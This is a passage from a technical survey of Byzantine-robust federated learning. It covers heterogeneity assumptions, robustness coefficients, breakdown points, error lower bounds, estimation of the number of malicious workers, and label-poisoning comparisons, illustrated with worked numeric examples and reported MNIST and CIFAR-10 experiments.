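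The two least-squares workers do not fit this assumption, because one always has input 1 and the other always input 0. The second worker's loss stays flat and B stays at 1, however many copies of (0, 1) that worker draws.

Toso and colleagues note that whitening, a linear rescaling of the inputs, can make data isotropic when the covariance is known and invertible. Workers with the same covariance can all use one rescaling. If their covariances differ, each worker needs its own, and the same parameters then define a different model of the original inputs at each worker.

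Toso and colleagues' extension to nonlinear models requires all honest workers to draw inputs from the same distribution, so only the relation between inputs and labels can differ. This might hold for hospitals with similar patients but different diagnostic habits, but it doesn't hold when each worker has images of a single digit, because the inputs then differ between workers. Both versions also assume fresh samples in every round, and they leave the reuse of a fixed dataset to future work.

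### Limiting the difference only at the start

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference only at the model where training starts, as the squared distance between the mean honest gradient and the honest gradient furthest from it. In the ten-worker example this value is 36 wherever training starts. For the two least-squares workers it is θ²/4 at the starting θ. Every problem has such a value, so the condition excludes no problems.

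Their algorithm is also designed for privacy. Before sending an update, each worker clips it to a fixed maximum length so that random noise can hide it, then adds the noise. Clipping also limits the size of the messages, which is the main purpose of the uniform limit in other proofs.

The starting difference still affects the guaranteed error. Under a uniform limit, the error that remains after long training is proportional to κG². In Islamov and colleagues' result, even without the error from privacy noise, it is proportional to √κ + κ^(1/3) times a quantity that includes the starting difference and the starting excess loss. With κ = 0.01, √κ + κ^(1/3) is about 0.32, compared with a factor of 0.01 under the uniform limit. The starting excess loss also keeps the guaranteed error above zero when all honest workers hold identical data.

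Islamov and colleagues return to the uniform limit for training with Byzantine workers but no privacy noise, because their general result would give a weaker guarantee in that case. Their weaker assumption therefore helps mainly when training must also be private.

### Estimating G and B

G and B are hard to measure even in an experiment where the researchers know which workers are honest. The condition has to hold at every model, and Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that finding tight values would mean exploring the whole space of models. They used a shortcut for logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of one digit:

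1. They trained without Byzantine workers to find the optimum.
2. They chose a model very far away, with every parameter equal to 10,000.
3. They computed the variance and the squared honest gradient at 101 evenly spaced models on the line between the two.
4. For the uniform limit, they took the largest variance on the line.
5. For (G, B), they tried 100 values of B² and found the smallest G² that fitted all 101 models for each one. They kept the pair that gave the smallest theoretical error.

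The uniform limit led to a much larger error bound than the chosen pair did. A uniform limit exists for this task, because the pixel values restrict how long the gradients can be and any regularization term cancels when workers are compared, but it is too large to be useful.

The shortcut can underestimate the differences, because the variance may be larger at models off the line. An error bound calculated from these estimates is therefore not guaranteed to hold. In linear regression, researchers can calculate θ*, L_max and μ directly and use Proposition 1, but this requires all the honest workers' data.

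A server in a real deployment has neither those data nor a list of honest workers. At any one model, it could compute the variance for every group of n − f workers. One of these groups is the honest one, so the honest variance lies between the smallest and largest results. In the ten-worker example, that range runs from 0, if workers 1 and 2 are lying, to 12, if they are honest. Liars can raise the upper end without limit by sending extreme vectors.

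A useful limit therefore has to come from outside the training run, for example from a pilot study with trusted institutions. Rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean need only f to run, so a poor estimate of G or B changes the accuracy the operator can expect but not the models these rules produce. With centered clipping, a poor estimate can also affect the models, because a suitable clipping radius depends on how widely the honest vectors are spread.

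## How large the unavoidable error is and how many liars can be tolerated

G and B describe the honest workers, but the final error also depends on the server's aggregation rule. The robustness coefficient κ measures how well a rule handles differences between honest vectors. Together, G, B and κ give an upper limit on the error of training with that rule. A separate result gives a lower limit on the error of any algorithm, and a fraction of liars at which no algorithm can guarantee anything.

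### How far a rule can miss the honest average

Allouah and colleagues introduced κ in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × (variance of S)

The variance is again the average squared distance from the mean. The inequality has to hold for every group of n − f vectors because the honest group is unknown to the server. When S is the honest group, the right-hand side does not depend on the liars' vectors. The plain average has no finite κ, since one liar can move it any distance.

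If n − f of the vectors are identical, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly that vector. This requirement puts a lower limit on κ. Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. The rule must return 0. But the honest group might consist of the f workers that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. The mean of that group is f/(n − f), and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error, f²/(n − f)², by this variance gives

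κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

In the ten-worker example, the rule must return the gradient that workers 3 to 10 share. If workers 1 to 8 are the honest ones, that gradient is 2 away from the honest mean. The squared error is 4 and the variance is 12, so κ is at least 1/3, which is 2/(10 − 4). The smallest possible κ is about 0.01 when 1% of workers lie, 0.125 at 10%, 0.5 at 25% and 2 at 40%.

Allouah and colleagues calculated κ for four common rules. With r = f/(n − 2f), and ignoring constant factors, the values are:

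| Rule | κ | When liars are very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | Falls towards 0 |
| Krum (ignoring the f furthest vectors) | 1 + r | Stays near a constant |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + r)² | Stays near a constant |
| Geometric median | (1 + r)² | Stays near a constant |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | Falls towards 0 |

Both medians and Krum keep a large κ even with a single liar. In an example with 101 workers, 51 send 0 and 50 send 1. If the liar is one of those that sent 0, the honest average is 0.5 and the honest variance is 0.25. Both medians return 0, and Krum can only return 0 or 1. The squared error is therefore 0.25, the same as the variance, so κ is at least 1 for all three. The trimmed mean drops one 0 and one 1 and returns 49/99, so its squared error is only about 0.0001 times the variance.

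Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule with κ = 2f/(n − 3f), which to their knowledge is the smallest proven value for any rule. It requires that fewer than a third of the workers lie. The rule is a form of centered clipping that sets its own radius:

1. Starting from a guess v, the server sorts the received vectors by their distance from v.
2. It takes the 2f-th largest distance as the clipping radius.
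3. It clips each vector's difference from v to that radius, adds up the results, divides by n − f and moves v by that amount.
4. It repeats these steps from the new v.

For the values 8, 8 and eight zeros, with f = 2 and a first guess of 2, the radius is the fourth-largest distance from the guess, which is 2. The guess moves to 0.5, then to 0.125, and approaches 0. Because the rule sets its radius from these distances, it doesn't need an estimate of the honest workers' variance, unlike ordinary centered clipping.

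### From one round to the whole of training

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues use κ to bound the training error. They assume that the workers send exact gradients and that the gradient of the honest loss changes by at most M per unit of distance. The server uses a learning rate of 1/M, and Rₜ denotes the rule's output in round t.

The first step bounds the rule's error in one round. By the definition of κ and (G, B)-dissimilarity,

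‖Rₜ − ∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ κ(G² + B²‖∇L(θₜ)‖²)

The next step relates this error to progress. With an exact gradient, a step at rate 1/M lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L(θₜ)‖²/(2M). An error in the gradient can cancel part of that gain:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≤ −(1/2M)‖∇L(θₜ)‖² + (1/2M)‖Rₜ − ∇L(θₜ)‖²

The loss is therefore sure to fall in any round in which the error is shorter than the gradient. Substituting the bound on the error and rearranging gives

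(1 − κB²)‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG² + 2M(L(θₜ) − L(θₜ₊₁))

The last step is to add up these inequalities over T rounds. Each round's final loss is the next round's starting loss, so all the losses in between cancel. Dividing by T and by 1 − κB² gives

average of ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2M(L(θ₀) − L\*)/((1 − κB²)T)

where L\* is the lowest possible honest loss. The second term depends on the starting point and fades as 1/T. The first term is the error floor, and more rounds do not reduce it.

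The derivation needs κB² to be less than 1. Otherwise the rule's error could be as large as the gradient itself, however far the model is from a solution, and the server might make no progress. Even below that limit, B raises the floor and can slow training. At κB² = ½, for example, the floor is twice as high as with B = 0, and the fading term is twice as large, so training can take twice as long. Allouah and colleagues saw some slowing in their experiments, but they leave open whether every robust algorithm must slow down.

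Since the bound applies to an average over rounds, at least one round's model must meet it. The server cannot identify that model because it doesn't have access to the honest gradient. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues have the server return the model for which the rule's output had the smallest norm. Under the uniform limit on heterogeneity, their guarantee for that model has a floor of 4κG² instead of κG².

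The last model is good enough if the squared honest gradient is always at least 2μ times the excess loss, the condition used in Proposition 1. Its excess loss then approaches a floor of at most

κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²))

and the rest of the error shrinks exponentially.

The ten-worker example meets both limits exactly. A rule that follows the majority has a squared error of 4 in every round, which is a third of the variance. With κ = 1/3, G² = 12, B = 0 and μ = 1, the floor is 4 for the squared gradient and 2 for the excess loss. If workers 1 and 2 are honest, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all end at 0, although the best model is 2. At 0, the honest gradient is −2, its square is 4, and the excess loss is 2.

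### A limit for every algorithm

A cleverer algorithm might do better than the rules above, but only up to a point. Theorem 1 of *Robust Distributed Learning* applies to any algorithm, whether or not it uses an aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for every set of honest losses with a given G and B only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

This fraction is the breakdown point. Below it, for any algorithm there are losses with

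‖∇L(output)‖² ≥ ¼ × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

The excess loss is then at least 1/(8μ) times the same fraction times G². When B = 0, the breakdown point is one half, and the error has the same form as in Theorem III. It grows in proportion to (f/n)G² when there are few liars.

The proof uses three groups of workers with quadratic losses:

| Number of workers | Loss of each | Lowest at | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
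| f | α(θ − z)²/2 | z | α |
| n − 2f | θ²/(2K) | 0 | 1/K |
| f | αθ²/2 | 0 | α |

As in the earlier two-scenario argument, the liars are either the f workers at z or the f workers at 0 with the same curvature. The server cannot tell which, and the best model differs between the two cases. Allouah and colleagues choose α, K and z to put the two best models far apart without violating (G, B)-dissimilarity in either case. Roughly, B limits how much the two curvatures can differ, and G limits z.

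If B = 0, all the curvatures must be equal. With ten workers, two liars, G² = 12 and μ = 1, the construction gives z = 8, which is the ten-worker example. The lower limit on the squared gradient is ¼ × ⅓ × 12 = 1. The server can achieve this limit by returning 1, the midpoint of the two possible answers, which is at distance 1 from each.

The robust rules' worst error was 4 on the same problem. Eight of the ten gradients are identical, and any (f, κ)-robust rule has to return that gradient, so it can't steer training to the midpoint. In this example, always returning the majority's gradient makes the worst squared gradient four times the minimum.

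Differences in curvature make the lower limit rise much faster as liars are added. With 20 workers, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f), which the theorem multiplies by G²/4, is:

| Liars | Share of workers | Factor if B² = 0 | Factor if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.214 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.333 | 1 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.5 | No guarantee |

In the example behind the entry for four liars, G² = 1 and μ = 1. Four workers have losses with curvature 3 and a minimum at 4/3, twelve have curvature 1/3 and a minimum at 0, and four have curvature 3 and a minimum at 0. The best model is 1 if the workers at 4/3 are honest and 0 if they are lying. At the midpoint between these two models, the squared gradient is ¼ in both cases, as the theorem requires.

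### Why fewer than half can be too many

With five liars among the 20 workers, the construction has five workers with steep losses at z, ten with nearly flat losses, and five with steep losses at 0. The flat losses barely change as the model changes, so those ten honest workers give the server almost no help in choosing between z and 0. The server has to rely mostly on the other ten workers, five of whom are lying.

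Making the flat losses flatter lets z grow without changing G or B. With G² = 1, B² = 2 and a curvature of 3 for the steep losses, z can be 10 if the flat losses have a curvature of 1/1,200, and 100 if they have a curvature of 1/120,000. The best model is close to z in one case and exactly 0 in the other, so the unavoidable error grows with z and has no upper limit.

The formula for the breakdown point follows from the same picture. For quadratic losses that share a minimum, B is the standard deviation of the curvatures divided by their mean. If f of the n − f honest workers have the same curvature and the rest have none, B² equals (n − 2f)/f, so f/n = 1/(2 + B²). The breakdown point is therefore the smallest fraction of liars at which, for a given B, the liars can be as numerous as the honest workers whose losses are not flat.

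Suppose a liar who claims to hold (1, 1000) joins the two least-squares workers from the previous section, whose data points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At a model θ, the server receives the gradients θ, 0 and θ − 1000. The best model is 0 if the first worker is honest and 1,000 if the liar's claim is true. The worker with input 0 has the same loss at both, so the server cannot tell which is right. This happens even though G is zero, which means the honest workers share a best model. B is 1 for these workers, so the breakdown point is 1/3, and one liar in three reaches it.

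### What the known rules achieve

A rule with the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would nearly close the gap between the upper and lower limits. The condition κB² < 1 would become f/n < 1/(2 + B²), the exact breakdown point. The floor would be

f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

which is four times the lower limit. But Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with a κ that small. A preliminary step that averages neighbouring vectors, nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), can bring κ down to a constant multiple of f/(n − 2f). That is enough for the right order of error, but if B is above zero, the guarantee fails before the fraction of liars reaches the breakdown point.

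The rule of Gaucher and colleagues leaves a smaller gap. Substituting κ = 2f/(n − 3f) into κB² < 1 gives

f/n < 1/(3 + 2B²)

For B² = 2, this limit is 1/7, whereas the breakdown point is 1/4. With 20 workers, the guarantee covers up to two liars, and the impossibility result applies from five. For three or four, this rule has no guarantee, but the theorem does not rule out success.

Without mixing, rules whose κ stays near a constant have much weaker theoretical guarantees when B is above zero. Gaucher and colleagues list κ = 4(1 + r)² for both medians, again with r = f/(n − 2f). Since κ is always above 4, the guarantee requires B² to be below ¼ however few liars there are.

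When B = 0, the gap in the breakdown point disappears. Any finite κ then satisfies κB² < 1, and the medians have a finite κ as long as fewer than half of the workers lie. Combining such a rule with NNM gives both the optimal breakdown point and the optimal order of error. As of 2026, no known rule achieves both for every B.

κG² can also overstate the unavoidable error when the honest workers' differences are spread over many directions. G² adds up these differences over all of the model's parameters, whereas the construction behind the lower limit places them all in a single direction, from 0 to z. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the error of some high-dimensional averaging methods does not grow with the number of parameters, which the usual definition of κ obscures. They extend their analysis to cover these methods.

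### Tests of the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues looked for a breakdown point in an experiment with ten honest workers, each holding MNIST images of a single digit. They trained a logistic regression model for 500 rounds, using a tenth of the dataset, and added between one and nine Byzantine workers that sent sign-flipped gradients. The server applied NNM followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

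All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. With ten honest workers, three liars make up 23% of the total and four make up 29%, so four is the smallest number that exceeds a quarter. The older theory set the breakdown point at one half and so did not predict failure this early.

The result is consistent with a breakdown point that falls as heterogeneity grows, but it is weak evidence for the exact formula. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but Allouah and colleagues did not measure B in this experiment. They estimated it for the same kind of task in a separate comparison of error bounds, using the shortcut described in the previous section. That shortcut searches only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, where the theoretical error becomes infinite. With four liars among 14 workers, the limit is 1.5. An estimate found this way can never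 predict failure at the number of liars for which it was made, so it cannot test the formula.

The experiment also used only one attack, and a stronger one might have caused failure with fewer liars. On the other hand, all four combinations have a κ above the theoretical minimum, so a better rule might have tolerated more liars. The theorem is about the worst set of losses for a given G and B, and the losses on handwritten digits need not resemble that worst case.

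Allouah and colleagues tested the size of the predicted error more directly on a linear regression task, where they could calculate the optimum and the curvatures. They used 20 honest workers, each with one data point, and between one and 19 liars. They estimated κ as the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance in any round under four attacks. The predicted and measured errors rose similarly on a logarithmic scale as liars were added. But once more than a quarter of the workers were liars, the predicted error exceeded the loss at the start of training and was no longer informative. Because κ came from the same attacks as the measured errors, the comparison does not show how well the bound predicts the effect of other attacks.

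### Adding noise

The derivation above assumed exact gradients. Ruan and colleagues extended it in 2026 to workers that compute gradients on mini-batches, with noise of variance σ². Ignoring constant factors, their limits on the average squared gradient after T rounds are:

| Method | Part that fades | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule without momentum | (σ² + Δ₀)/√T | κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) |
| Robust rule with worker momentum | ((1 + κ)σ² + Δ₀)/√T | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

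Here Δ₀ is the excess loss at the start. Without momentum, noise adds to the floor, as heterogeneity does. With momentum, noise contributes only to the part of the error that shrinks over the rounds, and that part halves when the number of rounds quadruples. With κ = 1/3, B = 0, σ² = 48 and G² = 12, momentum lowers the floor from 20 to 4, again ignoring constants. The remaining 4 comes from the differences between the workers' data, which is consistent with the gap that remained with momentum in the MNIST experiments described earlier.

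Karimireddy and colleagues proved that an algorithm must have an error of order (f/n)σ² if its result does not depend on which worker sent which vector. Momentum escapes this limit because it links each worker's messages over time. Gaucher and colleagues observe that, by contrast, a server can reach the optimal order of the heterogeneity floor without tracking which worker sent which vector. They found this somewhat surprising, but it fits the earlier argument that a server cannot tell from a longer record whether a consistently unusual worker is honest.

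Ruan and colleagues also prove that their floors are tight, but in a narrower sense than in Allouah and colleagues' theorem. They consider the worst rule that is (f, κ)-robust for a given κ, so nobody can prove a lower floor from κ, G and B alone. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may still have an error below the floor for its κ, and other algorithms may have a lower error again.

The lower and upper limits on the error can differ greatly. With one liar among 101 workers and B = 0, the lower limit for every algorithm is about 0.0025G². For the geometric median, κ is just over 4, so the floor in the upper limit is more than 4G². The true worst-case error of the geometric median lies between the two.

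### How quickly training reaches the floor

Even when the floor is fixed, some algorithms approach it with far less computation than others. Shi, Peng and colleagues separate the two questions. They assume the uniform limit on heterogeneity and measure error by the length of the honest gradient, not its square, so their floor is of order √κ × G. They then ask how many gradients each worker must compute to bring the remaining error down to ε. For non-convex losses and h honest workers, the number is at least of order

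MΔ₀ × (1/ε² + σ²/(hε⁴) + κσ²/ε⁴)

The term 1/ε² is the amount of training needed with exact gradients. The term σ²/(hε⁴) is the extra training needed because of noise when the server can average over all the honest workers, and it shrinks as more honest workers join. The term κσ²/ε⁴ is the further training needed because some workers may be lying. Adding workers does not shrink this term if the share of liars stays the same, because κ depends only on that share.

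With two liars among ten workers and the smallest possible κ, 1/3, the liars' term is about 2.7 times the ordinary noise term. With 200 liars among 1,000 workers, the ratio rises to about 267. The honest workers' noise averages out much better in the larger group, but the server cannot fully benefit from this while a fifth of the workers may be lying.

Shi and colleagues give an algorithm for non-convex losses that matches these limits up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, which have a curvature of at least μ in every direction, the floor in their upper bound on the length of the gradient is √(M/μ) times the floor in their lower bound. Gaucher and colleagues report an error in Shi and colleagues' analysis of how robust aggregation affects their accelerated method. The analysis as published requires a bound on M/μ. Gaucher and colleagues say that a corrected analysis exists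 but was not yet public in February 2026.

The ratio M/μ, called the condition number, largely determines how fast training converges on strongly convex losses. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number. Accelerated methods, which also use information from earlier steps, need a number proportional to its square root. Ignoring constants, they need a tenth as many rounds when the condition number is 100. This reduces communication, because every worker must communicate with the server in each round.

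Gaucher and colleagues show that an accelerated method with a robust rule can reach a floor for the excess loss of the same order as ordinary gradient descent. Accelerated methods can amplify errors in the gradient, and earlier theory suggested that acceleration would raise this floor by a factor of √(M/μ). They treat the rule's output as a gradient whose error has a fixed part of at most κG² and a part of at most κB² times the squared gradient.

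The accelerated method has a lower proven tolerance for liars. Ordinary gradient descent needs κB² to be below 1, but the proof for the accelerated method needs it to be below roughly 1/√(M/μ). If the condition number M/μ is 100, that limit is about 0.1. In the worst case, B² is as large as the condition number, so ordinary gradient descent tolerates a fraction of liars of about 1/100 and the accelerated method about 1/1,000, ignoring constants. These figures come from the best available proofs, and it is unknown whether an accelerated method could tolerate more liars.

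Gaucher and colleagues also save rounds by giving the server a substitute for the honest loss, such as the loss on a small clean dataset or the loss of one worker that the server trusts. The server does much of the optimization on the substitute and contacts the workers only to correct it. The number of rounds then depends on how much the curvature of the substitute differs from that of the honest loss, instead of on M. This approach relaxes the usual assumption that the server has no clean data. In their analysis, however, the trusted data only speed up training, and the floor remains of order κG²/μ.

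The experiments used logistic regression on MNIST with 40 honest workers. With one Byzantine worker and moderately different data, ordinary gradient descent was much slower than the new methods, and the training loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts. In wider tests with more liars and more varied data, the method that used a substitute without acceleration was about as robust as ordinary gradient descent, while the accelerated methods failed at smaller fractions of liars.

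## What robust rules get wrong when every worker is honest

Robust rules can lose accuracy even when every worker is honest. Training then needs the plain average of the workers' gradients, so a robust rule that returns anything else adds an error.

### No worker is typical

Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of workers hold the values −1 and +1 alternately. With nine workers, five hold −1 and four hold +1, so the mean is −1/9. The median and the geometric median are both −1. Krum also returns −1, because each −1 has more identical neighbours than each +1.

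With 2m + 1 workers, the mean is −1/(2m + 1), which approaches 0 as m grows, but all three rules still return −1. The rules are also unstable. If one of the nine workers switches from −1 to +1, the mean moves only from −1/9 to 1/9, but each rule's output jumps from −1 to +1.

These rules go wrong because they return a vector that represents the majority. This works when honest vectors cluster around their mean, but here no worker's value is near the mean, so no single worker can represent the group. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a rule that selects one worker per round must not only avoid dishonest workers but also select each honest worker about equally often. In this example, Krum selects from the same five workers every time.

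Suppose each worker has the loss (x − a)²/2, where a is its value. Training with any of the three rules ends at x = −1, where the average loss is 0.89. The lowest possible average loss is 0.49, at x = −1/9.

### How the rare digits disappear

Karimireddy and colleagues looked for the same effect in training on MNIST. They removed images until each digit had about half as many as the digit before it, which left the most common digit with about 500 times as many images as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and cut them into equal parts, one for each of 20 honest workers (the paper's appendix gives 24). They trained for 4,500 rounds with each of three random seeds.

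| Rule | Accuracy when workers' data are alike | Accuracy when data are sorted by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Centered clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |

Karimireddy and colleagues report that these models, despite accuracies of 80% to 90%, had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test set had the same imbalance as the training set, with the two most common digits making up about 75% of it and the top three about 87%. On a test set with equal numbers of every digit, a model that recognized only three of them would score at most 30%.

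The way the data were divided explains the loss. About half of the workers held only the most common digit, and about a quarter held only the second most common. The remaining quarter held the other eight digits. If a parameter raises the model's score for a rare digit, the one or two workers with images of that digit push it strongly upwards, while all the others push it slightly downwards. A plain average includes the strong push, but the median discards it.

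Larger batches do not help, because they reduce noise but not the differences between the workers' data. Bucketing, which averages random groups of vectors before applying the rule, recovers much of the lost accuracy.

Centered clipping lost no accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute this to its error bound, which is proportional to the fraction of Byzantine workers and so is zero when there are none. The bound depends on a suitable clipping radius, which was 10 in these runs. However, a radius large enough to avoid clipping any honest worker also lets each Byzantine worker pull the output further.

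### The price of tolerating liars

A better rule could avoid some of these losses but not all. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error when every worker is honest must grow with the number of liars it can tolerate.

Let f̂ be the number of liars that a rule tolerates, and f the number actually present. Suppose n − f̂ workers send 0 and f̂ workers send 1. The rule must return 0, because all the workers that sent 1 might be lying. But if everyone is honest, the correct answer is f̂/n, and the variance is f̂(n − f̂)/n². The squared error is then

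f̂/(n − f̂) × variance

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the exact worst-case errors that Yang and colleagues found for common robust rules. The trimmed mean has the smallest worst-case error possible for a rule that tolerates a given number of dishonest workers. With 21 workers, all honest, its worst squared error is 0.05 times the variance when it is set to tolerate one dishonest worker, 0.31 times when set to tolerate five, and 0.91 times when set to tolerate ten.

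The medians have no setting for f̂. They always protect against the largest possible minority of dishonest workers, so an operator who expects only one must still accept the error that comes with that protection. With 21 honest workers, the coordinate-wise median's worst squared error is also 0.91 times the variance. The geometric median's worst squared error equals the variance for any number of workers.

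The nine workers with values of −1 and +1 are a worst case for the median. Its squared error is 64/81 and the variance is 80/81, so the ratio is 4/5, the largest possible for nine workers. On the same values, the trimmed mean's error grows as it drops more of them. It returns −1/7 if it drops one value from each end, −1/5 if two, −1/3 if three, and −1 if four.

The median and the trimmed mean cause no error when the honest values are symmetric. For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both equal the mean, which is 3. The values from the workers with rare digits were not balanced by similar values on the other side.

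Errors in single rounds carry over into training, and Yang and colleagues prove tight lower bounds for training too. In the original ten-worker example, a rule that tolerates two liars ends at 0 even when all ten workers are honest and the best model is 1.6. The squared gradient at 0 is 2.56, a quarter of the variance across the honest workers (10.24).

### Guessing the number of liars

Most of the theory assumes that the server knows f. In practice the operator has to guess a value f̂, and Chen and colleagues study what happens when the guess is wrong.

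If the server's guess for f, the number of liars, is too low, training can diverge. Suppose eight honest workers send 0, two liars send 8,000, and the server uses a trimmed mean that tolerates one liar. The rule drops one 0 and one 8,000, and the other eight values average 1,000. The liars can make the output as large as they like by sending larger numbers. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge in this way even when all the honest workers have the same loss. The medians don't have this problem because they tolerate any minority of liars without an estimate of f.

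A guess that is too high does limited damage. Chen and colleagues prove that the robustness coefficient κ of a rule that tolerates f̂ liars, when f are present, is at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing has a κ of at most 84 times this value. The factor of 84 is large, but it does not depend on n, f or f̂, so the formula correctly describes how the best achievable error grows.

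Honest workers can have losses for which the long-run average of the squared gradient during training is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) × G², unless the model never moves. Here n is the number of workers, f is the number who lie, and f̂ is the operator's guess of f. With 16 workers, four of them lying, the factor multiplying G² is 0.5 if the operator guesses correctly and 1.4 if the guess is seven. With no liars, it is zero for a correct guess and 0.78 for a guess of seven. This lower bound falls to zero when the honest workers' gradients are identical, because G² is then zero.

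Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 16 workers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each honest worker trained on its own data for 49 or 98 steps between rounds and sent the resulting change in the model, while the dishonest workers sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy when the workers' data was very different (α = 0.1) and when it was similar (α = 10).

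| Liars tolerated (f̂) | No liars, α = 0.1 | No liars, α = 10 | Four liars, α = 0.1 | Four liars, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of dishonest workers usually reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. When every worker was honest, preparing for seven dishonest ones lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points if the workers held similar data, but by 22 if their data were very different. An operator whose workers hold similar data can therefore overestimate the number and lose little accuracy. With very different data, an overestimate lowers accuracy much more, but an underestimate can still ruin training.

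When workers' data differed greatly and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four liars than with none. This is likely because the trimmed mean always drops eight of the 16 values for each parameter. When four workers send large random numbers, many of the dropped values are false, so the rule discards fewer honest ones. Random noise is easy for the trimmed mean to remove, and this experiment does not show how the rule would do against liars who imitate honest workers.

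### When plain averaging does better

Plain averaging can be better than a robust rule when attackers are limited in what they can send. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies workers that follow the training procedure but have false labels in their data. In its example, a secure email system learns to detect spam, and attackers who cannot tamper with the software can still mark spam as legitimate.

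False labels can change a gradient by only a limited amount. In softmax regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into classes, each example's gradient is its input multiplied by the model's prediction errors. Changing the label changes those errors, but each one stays between −1 and 1, and the input stays the same. A poisoned worker's gradient can therefore be at most some distance A from the honest average.

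If f of n workers have false labels, the plain average differs from the honest workers' average by f/n times the gap between the poisoned and honest workers' averages. That gap is at most A, so plain averaging is guaranteed a squared error of at most (f/n)² × A².

The error of a robust rule depends instead on how much the honest workers differ. Peng and colleagues measure this by ξ, the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest average. They show that ξ is about as large as A in softmax regression when each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has, provided that the workers' inputs are of similar size. If A = ξ, the error floors, ignoring constant factors, are:

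| Rule | Error floor | One worker in ten poisoned | Four in ten poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (f/n)² × ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.16 ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | (f/n)² × ξ²/(1 − 2f/n)² | 0.016 ξ² | 4 ξ² |
| Centered clipping | (f/n) × ξ² | 0.1 ξ² | 0.4 ξ² |

Peng and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that treats all workers alike has a worst-case error of at least order (f/n)² × min(A², ξ²). When A is no larger than about ξ, plain averaging therefore has the best possible order of error, whatever the fraction of poisoned workers. The lower bound agrees with the (f/n)G² in Theorem III. If a small fraction f/n of the workers are at a distance of about ξ from the rest, the variance G² is about (f/n)ξ², so (f/n)G² is about (f/n)²ξ².

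The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed each label b to 9 − b, and in another it chose the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. When each worker held one class, plain averaging was the most accurate rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it was still less accurate than training without an attack. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because the poisoned worker held the only images of its class.

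When softmax regression was trained on MNIST with identically distributed data, the robust rules instead stayed close to the accuracy of training without an attack, and plain averaging was clearly worse. Honest gradients are close together in this setting, so ξ is small and a robust rule can remove the poisoned gradient with little loss.

The data may have to be very uneven before plain averaging beats the robust rules. In tests with a small neural network on MNIST, Peng and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter α and the probability that the poisoned worker flipped a label. Plain averaging was best at every flipping probability when α was 0.01, and at probabilities up to 0.8 when α was 0.03. Those splits are more uneven than the α = 0.1 split described as extreme in other experiments. When the flipping probability was zero, plain averaging won simply because the robust rules discard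 information from honest workers.

The guarantee for plain averaging holds only if A is finite. A Byzantine worker can send any vector, so no finite A exists. Plain averaging therefore suits systems where the operator can trust the software that computes the gradients but not the labels that users supply. It offers no protection if an attacker takes over that software or a hardware fault corrupts a gradient on its way to the server.

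## Attacks that hide among honest workers

Robust rules easily discard extreme vectors, so a well-informed attacker sends vectors that resemble honest ones. Blending in is easier when workers hold different data, because honest vectors then cover a wider range. The attacker can copy a vector that an honest worker sent or invent one that falls inside that range.

### Copying an honest worker

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced the mimic attack, in which all f Byzantine workers copy one honest worker's messages. The server receives that worker's vector f + 1 times and every other honest worker's vector once.

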